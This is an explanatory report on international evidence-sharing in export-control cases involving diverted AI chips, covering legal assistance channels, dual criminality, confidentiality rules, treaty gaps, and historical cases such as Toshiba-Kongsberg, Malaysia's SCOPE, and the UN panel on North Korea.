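# How governments share evidence about diverted AI chips and export violations

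## How one government asks another to investigate a company

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places, users or uses without a licence. People often evade these controls through diversion, which means declaring an acceptable buyer and then moving the goods to somebody else, usually through another country. The evidence ends up in more than one country, so investigators in each need help from officials in the others.

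Suppose a manufacturer in state A sells a server full of AI chips to a trading company in state B, which signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the server, where and for what. Two months later, a technician sees the server in a data centre in state C. A's law requires a licence to send it there, and nobody applied for one.

A's officials have the contract, the end-user statement, the export declaration and, from the manufacturer, the serial number. They cannot enter the warehouse in B or make a bank there disclose who paid. B's officials can do both, and can also get the paperwork for the re-export (the onward shipment from the country that first received the goods). But they have probably never seen the statement that the buyer signed for A, so they may see nothing wrong in their own files. C's officials could enter the data centre and read the serial number on the server's casing.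 They may see no reason to, because importing the server probably broke none of their laws and their government may be pleased to have it.

Governments restrict these chips because training and running large AI models takes thousands of them, and the same hardware can be used for weapons design and surveillance. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export the most capable chips to China. Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) links the spread of control regimes across advanced economies to the "technology war" between the two countries. Supplier states agree on some controls through four groups, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as setting a common understanding of which items to control. The American chip rules go well beyond what those groups have agreed. To that extent they are unilateral, and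 other states have no duty to enforce them. Requesting an investigation into a diverted server may therefore mean asking another country's police to spend time on a law their own country never passed.

### The channels, from an embassy visit to a court order

The least formal way to ask is a diplomatic approach. An ambassador or visiting minister from A raises the trading company with B's foreign or trade ministry, in conversation or in a written note. A can learn from the reply whether B is willing to look into the matter, which can be very useful, but a prosecutor couldn't use the reply to prove anything. There is no deadline, so an answer may take days or never come.

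Intelligence services share reports with their counterparts on the understanding that the recipient will not pass them on or use them openly without the sender's consent. Services that work together every day can share a report within hours. The same understanding normally keeps the reports out of court, because a defendant would want to know where they came from.

Police-to-police contact is more practical. An investigator from A, often one posted to the embassy in B, asks a local counterpart for whatever the counterpart can get without a court order. *Promoting Effective International Cooperation to Combat Transnational Corruption*, by the Singapore prosecutor Tan, says that in Singapore this includes statements and affidavits from witnesses who consent, company records that name shareholders and directors, and documents that people hand over voluntarily. Tan writes about bribery, but none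 of this depends on the offence. A sworn affidavit or an official extract from the company register may be good evidence in A if A's own rules accept it, but an officer's summary over the telephone is not. This help is much faster than help that needs a judge, but nobody has to answer, and questioning the trading company also warns it that it is being investigated.

Customs services can also request records from each other directly under customs mutual assistance agreements. A's customs service asks B's for the import entry, the cargo manifest and the declaration for the onward shipment, and compares them with what the exporter declared in A. If the goods left A as AI servers and left B as "computer accessories", the mismatch is itself evidence. Whether a prosecutor may use the records in court depends on the agreement, and the country that supplied them often has to consent first. B can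 send documents it already has on file within days or weeks, but a visit to a trader's premises takes longer.

In an end-use check, officials from the exporting country visit in person to look for the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, makes these visits both before it grants a licence and after delivery. A check after delivery is also called post-shipment verification. BIS sends its request to the company and, in many countries, to a ministry as well. American officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the consent of whoever controls the premises. The visit may last an hour, but arranging it can take weeks or months. An officer can testify to what he saw, including an empty rack. A refusal is much weaker evidence in court, but BIS can respond by putting the company on the Unverified List, which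 names foreign parties whose good faith it could not confirm through a check.

Mutual legal assistance is the formal channel by which one state (A) obtains evidence in another (B) for a criminal case. A prosecutor in A drafts the request, A's central authority (usually an office in the justice ministry) sends it, and B's central authority answers it. This is the channel for compelling a bank or company in B to produce records that a court in A will accept. It is slow, and most of the difficulties in chip cases that reach prosecutors will probably arise here.

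### What happens to a formal request

The American central authority is the Office of International Affairs in the Justice Department. The department's guidance to foreign prosecutors, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), asks every requesting state for the name of the investigating authority, the text of the law and its penalty, the alleged facts, and the purpose of the request, including how the help sought relates to the offence. A request for a search must also describe precisely the place to search and the items to seize. Requests stay confidential only if the requesting state asks for that. This is easy to forget, and the omission is serious when the suspect can ship the evidence abroad.

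How much the requesting state must show depends on what it asks for. For bank and business records, or a compulsory interview, it must show only that they are relevant to the investigation. A search warrant, or the content of emails, requires probable cause, which means trustworthy information that would lead a careful person to believe that a crime took place and that evidence of it is in the place named. A Singaporean prosecutor therefore has to show much less to get a server maker's sales ledger from California than to get its managers' emails.

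Singapore's procedure involves more agencies. The Attorney-General's Chambers receives the request and consults the agencies concerned, the Ministry of Law gives the instruction to grant it, and the Chambers or the police then carry it out, with a court order where the law requires one. According to *Mutual Legal Assistance*, by the Attorney-General's Chambers, a request for company documents also needs a certificate that a person in the requesting country could be compelled to produce the same thing under that country's law. The grounds for refusal that Tan lists include offences of a political character, harm to the public interest, an excessive burden on Singapore's resources, and prejudice to a criminal matter in Singapore. The last could easily arise with chips, since the requested state may have opened its own case against the same company.

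In July 2026 a minister told parliament that Singapore executes straightforward requests in as little as three days and complex ones in about ten weeks on average, and that longer delays are mostly due to missing facts or unmet legal requirements (Singapore Ministry of Law, *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai*, 2026). Tan gives averages of 9 months for 2013 and 8.3 months for 2014. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the older averages ran from the day a request arrived and included time spent waiting for missing information, while the minister did not say when his count began. The *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rated the country's international cooperation "substantial", the second-highest of four grades, but noted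 delays and said Singapore could make better use of formal channels. Singapore sends only about a quarter as many formal requests as it receives and relies heavily on informal contact, according to the task force's summary, *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), now five years old, reports that the FBI took 12 to 18 months on average to return results on foreign requests before it set up a special unit in 2015. Between December 2016 and May 2020, the average was about four months per item, which covers only the FBI's part of the work. In April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams that handled incoming requests each had more than 150 cases, the most that their office had considered manageable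 in 2013.

The audit describes two main causes of delay. The first is that many requests arrive without enough facts to satisfy an American judge, so staff have to write back for more, sometimes asking the same country the same questions in case after case. The second is that, before the reforms, officials generally put foreign requests last, behind extraditions and America's own outgoing requests. In 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain. The department worried that foreign governments would answer American requests just as slowly, which was a reasonable fear because the system runs largely on reciprocity.

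The U.S. Department of Justice's *Time Required*, an archived page of guidance, warns American prosecutors that even routine bank records may take months to obtain from abroad, and that work nearly stops in some countries during the July and August holidays. In Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit*, former department lawyers said that prosecutors risk losing information and witnesses if they cannot act quickly on a tip. In a chip case, the servers could also be moved during the delay.

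### Leads and evidence

Investigators distinguish between lead information, which a government passes on to start or steer an inquiry but which may not be used in court, and evidence that a court will accept. The same document can be either. An informant's photograph of an invoice in the trading company's office is a lead, but the invoice is evidence if the company's bank produces it under a court order, with a certificate from the person who keeps the records.

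Suppose A's intelligence service learns that the server left a particular warehouse in B on a particular night. A gives B's police the address and date and asks them not to reveal the source. The police check the customs file for that date, find a declaration that does not match the weight of the cargo, and use it to apply for a warrant without disclosing the tip. This works only if the tip leads to evidence that B's police can find independently. Otherwise, they have nothing to show a judge, and the inquiry may stop even if everyone involved believes the tip.

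Leads also improve formal requests. A central authority that wants a precise description of the place and the items will do little with a request for "all records concerning diversion", but it can act on one that names a bank, an account and three dates. So investigators tend to find out through informal channels where a document is before they formally request it. Tan notes that Singapore allows for this in complex cases by letting the requesting state submit a draft, which a case officer then works through with it.

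### When the conduct is a crime in only one country

Dual criminality means that the requested state gives certain kinds of help only if the conduct would be a crime in both states. In the United States, it applies to searches and the content of communications, but not to ordinary business records. Singapore's version appears in its requirement that countries with which it has no treaty promise to help it in a future case about an offence that "corresponds" to the one in their request.

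This condition is hard to meet when the export control is unilateral. If A asks B to search the trading company because it sent a server to C without A's licence, B's lawyers may find no matching offence in B's law, because B never required a licence for that server. But if the company also told B's customs that the crate held office computers for a buyer in a fourth country, A's prosecutor can base the request on that lie, since lying on a customs form is a crime in B, as it is almost everywhere. The test generally compares the conduct rather than the names of the offences, so the two states need not have the same statute. Fraud can also serve as the matching offence, as in the charges that Singapore brought in 2025 over Nvidia servers.

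Substituting a false-declaration charge for a licensing charge works only if someone lied to B's customs. A trading company that declares the server truthfully there, and breaks only its promise to the seller in A, may have committed no customs offence in B. The substitute charge can also limit how A uses the evidence, because treaties and undertakings often restrict evidence to the purpose stated in the request. A prosecutor who asks for bank records to prove a false declaration may need B's permission before using them to prove a breach of the licensing rules.

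### What the law stops governments from sharing

Legal limits also apply to the requesting state when it decides how much of its own file to send with the request. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes American export licence files confidential. It covers licence applications, the decisions on them, evidence from investigations, and information obtained or supplied under international agreements. Officials must withhold all of this from the public unless the Commerce Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. The results of individual end-use checks go to Congress but have the same protection under a separate provision in Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

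The subsection restricts public disclosure and does not mention foreign governments. Giving a licence file to a foreign agency in confidence is hard to describe as public disclosure, but filing it in open court abroad could more easily count as such. An American official who sends the file cannot fully control what a foreign judge will do with it. A careful official would therefore want the Secretary's determination, or a firm promise of confidentiality, before sending anything that a court might make public.

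Grand jury secrecy is stricter. A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids prosecutors to disclose what happens before the grand jury, but a judge may authorise disclosure at the American government's request when a foreign court or prosecutor seeks the material for an official criminal investigation. Because this requires an application to a judge, prosecutors with a choice may prefer to send records they obtained some other way.

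Intelligence is the hardest kind of information to share. Even among American agencies, section 1761(h) requires officials to share enforcement information only to the extent that they can still protect intelligence and law enforcement sources and methods. A foreign police force is unlikely to get more than the Commerce Department does. It may receive only a conclusion, such as "the servers are in this building", without learning how anyone knows, and it then has to decide how far to trust the sender.

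Article 4 of China's International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, adopted in October 2018, bars any organisation or individual in China from giving evidence or assistance to a foreign country for a criminal case without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The United States can request evidence formally under its mutual legal assistance agreement with China, as the law firm K&L Gates (2017) notes. But if the server's last known address is a data centre in China, a manager there who emails the serial number to an American prosecutor without approval breaks Chinese law, and the officials who could approve the email work for a government that objects to the export controls. In most chip cases, the proof therefore has to come from A and B.

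### Who has a treaty with whom

A treaty obliges governments to provide help that would otherwise be a favour. It defines what each side must provide and what a request must contain. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived page *Treaty Requests* calls this route generally faster and more reliable than letters rogatory, the older practice in which a court in one country asks a court in another for help as a courtesy. Treaty coverage is uneven among six places that matter for AI hardware.

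| Between | Instrument |
|---|---|
| United States and Japan | Bilateral treaty, in force since 2006 |
| United States and Malaysia | Bilateral treaty, signed in 2006 |
| United States and Taiwan | Agreement of 2002 between the two sides' unofficial representative offices |
| United States and Singapore | Agreement of 2000, for drug trafficking only |
| United States and Indonesia | Apparently no bilateral treaty |
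| Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia | Regional treaty of 2004 among Southeast Asian states |
| Japan and any of Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Taiwan | Apparently no bilateral treaty |
| Taiwan and any of Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia | Apparently no bilateral treaty |

The gap between the United States and Singapore is the most awkward because so much electronics trade passes through the city. Their agreement, going by its title in the library catalogue VIAF, covers only "the Investigation of Drug Trafficking Offences" and the seizure of the proceeds. A Singapore order does name the United States as a "prescribed foreign country", which makes it eligible for assistance, but the order limits several kinds of help to drug cases, according to Legal Wires, a site that summarises legislation. The site showed the order as current in March 2026. An American prosecutor with a chip case would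 presumably have to request help as a country without a treaty does, with a written promise that the United States will help Singapore in a comparable case.

The lack of a treaty makes requests less convenient but does not prevent them. The United States also accepts requests without a treaty, as a matter of courtesy and reciprocity, and lets foreign authorities email them directly to the Justice Department. All of the six except Taiwan have also joined the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which obliges members to help one another when an organised group commits a serious crime across borders. This might cover a smuggling ring, if the offence is serious enough in law, but probably not a single salesman who lied on a form. Taiwan has the fewest options because few governments recognise it as a state and it cannot join United Nations conventions. Its prosecutors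 depend on the agreement with the United States, promises of reciprocity and police contacts.

### Allied enforcement groups

Some governments have tried to avoid arranging cooperation from scratch for each case. In June 2023 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to formally coordinate their export control enforcement, building on the information they already shared, as BIS announced in *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023). The group, which calls itself the Export Enforcement Five, held its second annual meeting in Washington in September 2024. There it committed to more joint investigations and warned businesses about shipments to Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Aiming to Expand Joint Export Control Investigations* (2024). The *Joint Statement on the Second Annual Export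 Enforcement Five Conference* (2024) is about Russia's purchases for its war in Ukraine.

Also in 2023, the G7 countries responded to Russian evasion by setting up a Sub-Working Group on Export Control Enforcement. *G7 Announces Joint Initiative to Combat Russian Sanctions and Export Control Evasion*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, explains that enforcement agencies can exchange operational information through the group. An investigator can learn from such a group whom to call in Ottawa or Tokyo, and whether a company's name has come up there before. Its members mostly share leads, and a prosecutor who wants the bank records still has to send a formal request.

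Outsiders can't easily judge how active either group is in 2026. Neither seems to have published anything about joint work on AI chips, and in February 2026 ECFR's *Economic statecraft* (2026), a think-tank paper for the G7, still recommended that the members develop an export control toolkit. Membership is also a problem in chip cases. The United States belongs to both groups and Japan belongs to the G7, but Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan belong to neither.

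## Toshiba's machine tools and Malaysia's centrifuge parts

In 1986 and 1987 the United States told Japan and Norway that two of their manufacturers had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers. In 2003 American and British intelligence officers told Malaysia's police that a local factory had made parts for Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Both claims were true, but Japan denied the accusation for about a year, and Malaysia had no law it could use to punish the factory.

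### Nine axes on the machine, two on the form

The sales to the Soviet Union broke the rules of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to restrict exports to communist countries from 1950 until 1994. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls CoCom a gentlemen's agreement. Members decided unanimously what to embargo, but no treaty bound them, and each relied on its own customs service and police to enforce the embargo. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and could receive complaints, but a member government had to investigate them.

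Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian defence study, traces the deal to autumn 1979, when Soviet trade officials asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. The firm found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, and in April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across, moving along nine axes at once to shape complicated curves. The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer, which sold them for about $2 million.

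CoCom's rules allowed exports of two-axis controllers, so both companies described the equipment as two-axis. Toshiba Machine gave Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) a false model number and said the machines were for an electric power utility in Leningrad. MITI certified that the machines needed no licence, and they went to the Baltic shipyard in the same city. Wicken points out that neither country's customs service was equipped to inspect such goods, so in practice officials checked the exporter's papers. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines in the same way.

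### Why Japan's first inquiry found nothing

The sale came to light through Kazuo Kumagai, who worked in Wako Koeki's Moscow office. He knew about it because computer programs for the machines had reached Moscow through him, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). After Wako Koeki dismissed him, he allegedly threatened to expose the sale unless somebody paid him. Nobody did, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom, which informed Japan. Pentagon officials later said they had discovered the sale from other clues, and King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) says both accounts may be true.

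MITI ran the inquiry and held ten interviews with the people involved, according to *Japan Export Control Violation Cases* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary that draws on parliamentary records. In March 1986 officials told other ministries that they had found no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports. By then the companies had organised a cover-up. The Tokyo court found that, after Kumagai's disclosure, everyone involved agreed to destroy documents and send MITI a false report. Toshiba later hired an American law firm to investigate, which found that employees had thrown records into the factory furnaces while executives all stuck to the same story, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

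MITI was badly placed to detect the deception. It had approved the exports based on the company's description. To test that description, officials needed either to inspect the machines, which were in a Soviet shipyard, or to seize the production records before anyone burned them. They had only an informant's letter and interviews with suspects who had agreed on what to say. Wrubel also cites a Japanese press allegation that a MITI official had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules, which would have given the ministry another reason not to investigate thoroughly.

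American complaints to Japan had little effect at first. A CIA officer who worked on the case describes three attempts in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article for the agency's internal journal that the agency declassified in 2014. In the first half of 1986 the United States made a formal complaint based on early intelligence, and Japan denied the allegations. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defence, complained again with fuller intelligence, and the Japanese government used information from Toshiba to reject the complaint. In January 1987 the Americans presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris, and Japan denied the allegations again.

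On 12 March Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that companies in two CoCom countries had seriously damaged American security, and The Washington Times soon named them. At the end of the month MITI opened a full investigation, and Toshiba Machine admitted that the machines had nine axes. MITI filed a criminal complaint on 28 April, and police searched the company two days later.

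Accounts differ on what led to the admission. In Hamamoto's summary, it came during MITI's own investigation, before the criminal complaint, whereas Time credits police officers who questioned employees until they told the truth. Wicken gives more weight to the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, directly approaching his Japanese counterpart. In all three accounts, the proof came from people inside the company. American intelligence may have helped officials ask better questions, but the CIA removed parts of the article, apparently including a description of the evidence, before releasing it.

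### Norway compares the application with the contract

Norway's inquiry started almost as badly. The United States presented its accusation to Norway's CoCom delegation on 26 and 27 January 1987, but the American delegation was divided, and some of its members hadn't known the subject would come up. Norwegian officials had already heard several similar accusations that came to nothing. The trade ministry made much the same mistake MITI had made a year earlier. It reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications and found no sign of a violation in the company's own papers.

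However, the foreign ministry had also told the director of public prosecutions, who could bring in the police. According to Wicken, investigators searched Kongsberg's archives for the contracts on 21 March. They took statements from witnesses, and at the end of the month their leaders flew to the United States to hear what the Americans knew. They confirmed the allegation shortly afterwards, about ten weeks after the Paris meeting.

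Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in Norway, so the police charged Bernard John Green, the British sales manager who had signed the application, with giving the trade ministry false information. This charge was clearly of limited use at Kongsberg, because other people there had probably known about the sale but only Green had signed the form. American politicians were irritated that he was the only person charged that spring.

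The police continued investigating. In October they charged three people and reported that they had examined 141 controllers sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, of which 112 had been exported in breach of CoCom's rules. That total overstates the damage, because most of the 112 were three-axis units, which western governments usually licensed if the exporter asked. Wicken counts 17 controllers that gave Soviet industry something it could not have obtained under the rules.

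### The trial and the sanctions

MITI's lost year limited the charges prosecutors could bring. Japan had a three-year time limit for prosecuting these offences. By the dates in Hamamoto's summary, the last of the nine-axis machines left Japan in June 1983, so the limit for the machines expired in June 1986, about three months after MITI reported that it had found nothing. That left prosecutors with 12 cutter heads shipped on 20 June 1984 and the computer programs sent to Moscow that July. They indicted Toshiba Machine and two employees on 15 June 1987, less than a week before the limit for the cutter heads expired.

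The machines were worth about ¥4.1 billion, the cutter heads cost ¥23 million to make, and the programs were worth ¥739,000. In March 1988 the court fined the company ¥2 million, then about $15,700, and gave the employees suspended sentences of ten months and a year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported. The judges acknowledged that both men had followed instructions from above. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba's own lawyers concluded that Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales at its highest level.

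The other penalties were much heavier. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. The parent company's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

Many members of Congress wanted to punish the firms, and on 1 July 1987 some of them smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Reagan administration disagreed. A paper that the CIA has since released argues that mandatory sanctions would prevent the government from weighing their effects on American interests, and that it could achieve more by working with Japan and Norway on better controls. Congress passed the sanctions anyway in August 1988, and they took effect in December. For three years, federal agencies could not buy from Toshiba, Toshiba Machine or the Norwegian companies, and the United States banned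 imports of Toshiba Machine's products.

Japan and Norway had both confirmed the sale more than a year before these sanctions, so the sanctions cannot explain why they investigated. But the threat of sanctions probably sped up reform. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, wrote to President Reagan promising a law that would make it a crime to break CoCom's rules.

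### How much harm did the machines do?

American officials said the machines had let the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to find. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official who thought that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, which is too wide to be very useful.

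The dates do not fit this account well. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s. In March 1988, Hamamoto notes, members of Japan's parliament discussed a letter in which an American assistant secretary of defence wrote that the Soviet Union had quiet propellers three years before Toshiba Machine's first illegal export. The trade minister said that Japan had never concluded that the sale made the submarines quieter.

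Toshiba also claimed that a French company had sold the Soviets similar equipment first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Norwegian police found partial support for the claim. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg had supplied controllers to Soviet shipyards, including the Baltic yard, mostly for French five-axis machines that cut propellers and turbine blades. The Tokyo court found no proof that the Toshiba deal had harmed international peace and security, and took this into account in sentencing.

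Toshiba's machines may well have let the shipyard make better propellers, or more of them. But the larger estimates of damage seem to depend on the assumption that the Soviets had no quiet propellers before 1983, which is probably wrong. The case against the companies did not rely on those estimates, because the false declarations were illegal whatever effect the machines had.

### Boxes with the maker's logo

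Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist who had helped build Pakistan's nuclear bomb, ran a network that sold other countries centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Malaysian case began on 4 October 2003, when the authorities at the Italian port of Taranto searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya, and confiscated five containers. The ship's manifest listed "used machine parts", according to a speech by President Bush that the Malaysian opposition leader Lim Kit Siang quoted. The containers held centrifuge components in wooden boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff.

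On 10 November an officer from the CIA and another from MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, met the head of Special Branch, the intelligence arm of Malaysia's police. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), a detailed account of the inquiry, they told him about the seizure, the logo and a Pakistani nuclear expert, whom the police did not name. They also said that B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, had used SCOPE to make the parts. They asked for help and mentioned the "intense interest in this matter at the highest levels" of both governments. This was lead information, but it was supported by goods in Italian custody, which nobody in Malaysia could destroy.

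The police briefed the prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, three days later, and he ordered a detailed investigation. Abdullah's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, according to VOA. In early February 2004 the inquiry became public, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, openly named SCOPE. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reported that the prime minister promised an investigation "without fear or favour" but also called the parts "generic". Lim Kit Siang complained that the police had earlier called the allegation baseless.

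The police published their findings on 20 February, just over three months after the meeting with the CIA and MI6. Their main witness was Tahir, who was married to a Malaysian and was a permanent resident. He described meetings with Libyan officials in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai, and a sale of used centrifuges to Iran for about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. He also named middlemen in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain. According to SCOPE's records, the company sent an order of 14 types of component, worth about 13 million ringgit, to a trading firm in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

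SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted this. Tahir had presented the order that way, and the aluminium, 300 tonnes of it from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, was not a controlled material. Tahir had also installed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, at the factory. Staff said Tinner took back his drawings when each component was finished and erased the copies on the company's computer, supposedly to protect trade secrets. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure, and reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

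This is reasonable evidence that the machinists did not know what they were making, but weaker evidence that the managers did not know, since they might have asked why a consultant on an oil and gas order was erasing the drawings. The police relied largely on statements by Tahir and the staff, and on papers that documented delivery only as far as Dubai.

They also showed photographs of the seized parts to experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The board said it would need to see a significant portion of the assembly. The ship carried 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which looks like an order for about 2,200 identical machines and was better evidence than the photographs. An engineer with a few of the parts and an assembly drawing could probably have determined in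 an afternoon whether they were for a centrifuge.

### What Malaysian law could punish

The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as requiring Malaysia to account for nuclear materials such as uranium, but not for equipment. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers some specialised equipment, but Malaysia had not signed it. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover parts like these.

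Dual criminality would therefore have been an obstacle to a formal request based on unlicensed export. The charge that Norway used would have been difficult too, because SCOPE's papers gave a destination in Dubai and the goods did go there. Tahir then sent them on to Libya, and the police found no sign that SCOPE's managers knew.

The police suggested that other governments look at their own citizens, noting that most of the middlemen were Europeans from countries that had accepted stricter nuclear export rules than Malaysia had. They also passed on Tahir's claim that the BBC China had carried other goods for Libya's programme and that nobody had stopped them, which the police found surprising. The day after the report came out, Malaysia's foreign minister would not say what would happen to Tahir, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004).

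Malaysia closed the gap with the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires permits for exporting sensitive goods, including dual-use equipment, and also covers brokering and goods in transit. In 2025 the government used the Act to require permits for exports of American AI chips. The SCOPE case exposed the gap, but it was probably not the only reason for the Act. The police had not recommended a new law, and parliament adopted one only six years later. In the meantime, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, had obliged every state to control such exports.

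### Evidence, pressure and speed

Norway confirmed the main allegation in about ten weeks and Malaysia in just over three months, but Japan took about sixteen months from Kumagai's letter. All three governments had reasons to protect the company involved, so reluctance does not explain the difference. MITI had approved Toshiba Machine's exports, the Norwegian state owned Kongsberg, and the Malaysian prime minister's son had a large stake in SCOPE's parent. Pressure does not explain it either, since Japan received repeated American complaints before it investigated properly.

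The quality of the evidence explains more. Malaysia's police could start from goods the suspects no longer controlled and could question Tahir. Norway's police found the contracts still in Kongsberg's files. MITI had to rely on what the companies chose to tell it, and by the time anyone searched Toshiba Machine, employees had had more than a year to burn records.

A second accusation against Toshiba rested on weaker evidence. In August 1987, as the row over the machine tools was calming down, the CIA told American officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan promised a complete investigation, and by October it had replied that Toshiba had done nothing wrong. The administration and Congress then fought over what the intelligence proved. The CIA officer eventually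 briefed a group of senior officials on all the intelligence. He heard afterwards that Colin Powell had left unconvinced, and that another official thought the United States had sent troops into countries on weaker evidence.

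## United Nations expert panels on North Korea

In resolution 1874 of 2009, the United Nations Security Council created a panel of experts to monitor its sanctions over North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. The panel belonged to no single government, whereas the accusations against Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg and SCOPE came mainly from American officials. The governments that received those accusations had to decide how far to trust the officials. The panel wrote to governments and companies in its own name and published its findings twice a year, until Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024.

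### Letters instead of search warrants

The panel had eight members, from the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The UN Secretary-General assigned each a field, such as shipping, finance or customs. The Japanese member, who covered nuclear matters for the panel's last three years, describes the work in a memoir, 須江 (2024), *解散に至った国連北朝鮮専門家パネル回顧録*. He checked satellite images, searched databases for the backgrounds of companies and research institutes, and used network analysis software to map the connections between them. From 2022 he also travelled to gather information.

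None of the panel's eight experts could search a warehouse or summon a witness. Resolution 1874 only urged states and others to cooperate with them. Their main tool was a letter called a request for information. When the panel learned of a possible violation, it wrote to the governments, companies or individuals who seemed to be involved, showed them the evidence and asked whether the facts were right. It usually also asked which organisations or people had taken part, how it had happened and what the recipient would do about it. In a shipping case, a full answer might include the cargo documents and the name of whoever had chartered the vessel.

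The panel risked less than criminal investigators do when it showed its evidence to a suspect, because it had no power to seize records and was not preparing a trial. In a criminal investigation, showing a suspect the evidence is usually a mistake because the suspect may destroy records, as Toshiba Machine's employees did after they heard about the informant's letter. The panel's letters could also stop a violation before it happened. 須江 recalls that a planned academic exchange with North Korea fell through after one letter, and that some recipients replied that they would not go ahead with planned exports. He and his colleagues worded the letters carefully, partly because they needed the recipients' help and partly to avoid frightening people out of legitimate business.

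Recipients had four to six weeks to reply. Very few met the deadline, according to the memoir, which gives no percentage. Some sent detailed answers months later, and the panel would still add a late reply to its draft if every member agreed.

The panel had little room for delay. For each spring report, it sent its letters by late November, collected replies in late December, argued over the text in January and gave it to the Council's sanctions committee in early February. For the autumn report, the letters had to go out by early June, so a new member who started on 1 May had about a month to find matters to ask about.

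### What the panel had to prove

In 2006, a working group of the Security Council drew up general standards for how the Council's sanctions monitors should work. UN Security Council (2024), the draft resolution that Russia vetoed, recalled them in its preamble. Under these standards, experts should corroborate their information, preferably with documents and independent sources, and let the people they accuse respond. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and no judge tested the experts' findings.

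The request letter gave the accused a chance to respond. The panel's reports summarised the replies or printed them in annexes, so a government's denial appeared alongside the evidence. The reports also recorded who had not answered, so a company that ignored the letter risked its bank reading about it there.

The members also checked one another. They went through each draft on a shared screen, paragraph by paragraph, and all eight had to sign it before it went to the committee. 須江 admits that they sometimes insulted each other, and that members who lost their temper abruptly left the call. Members also gave way on some paragraphs in return for support on others that mattered more to them.

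Every member of the panel could veto a finding. The published findings were hard to dismiss as American propaganda because a Russian and a Chinese expert had signed them too. However, the panel may have softened or dropped some well-supported findings because one member objected, and readers of the reports could not tell where that had happened.

The panel could recommend people, companies and ships for designation, which means formally adding them to a sanctions list. The Security Council's sanctions committee, called the 1718 Committee after the resolution that created it, made the decision. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and it works by consensus, so any one of them could block a designation.

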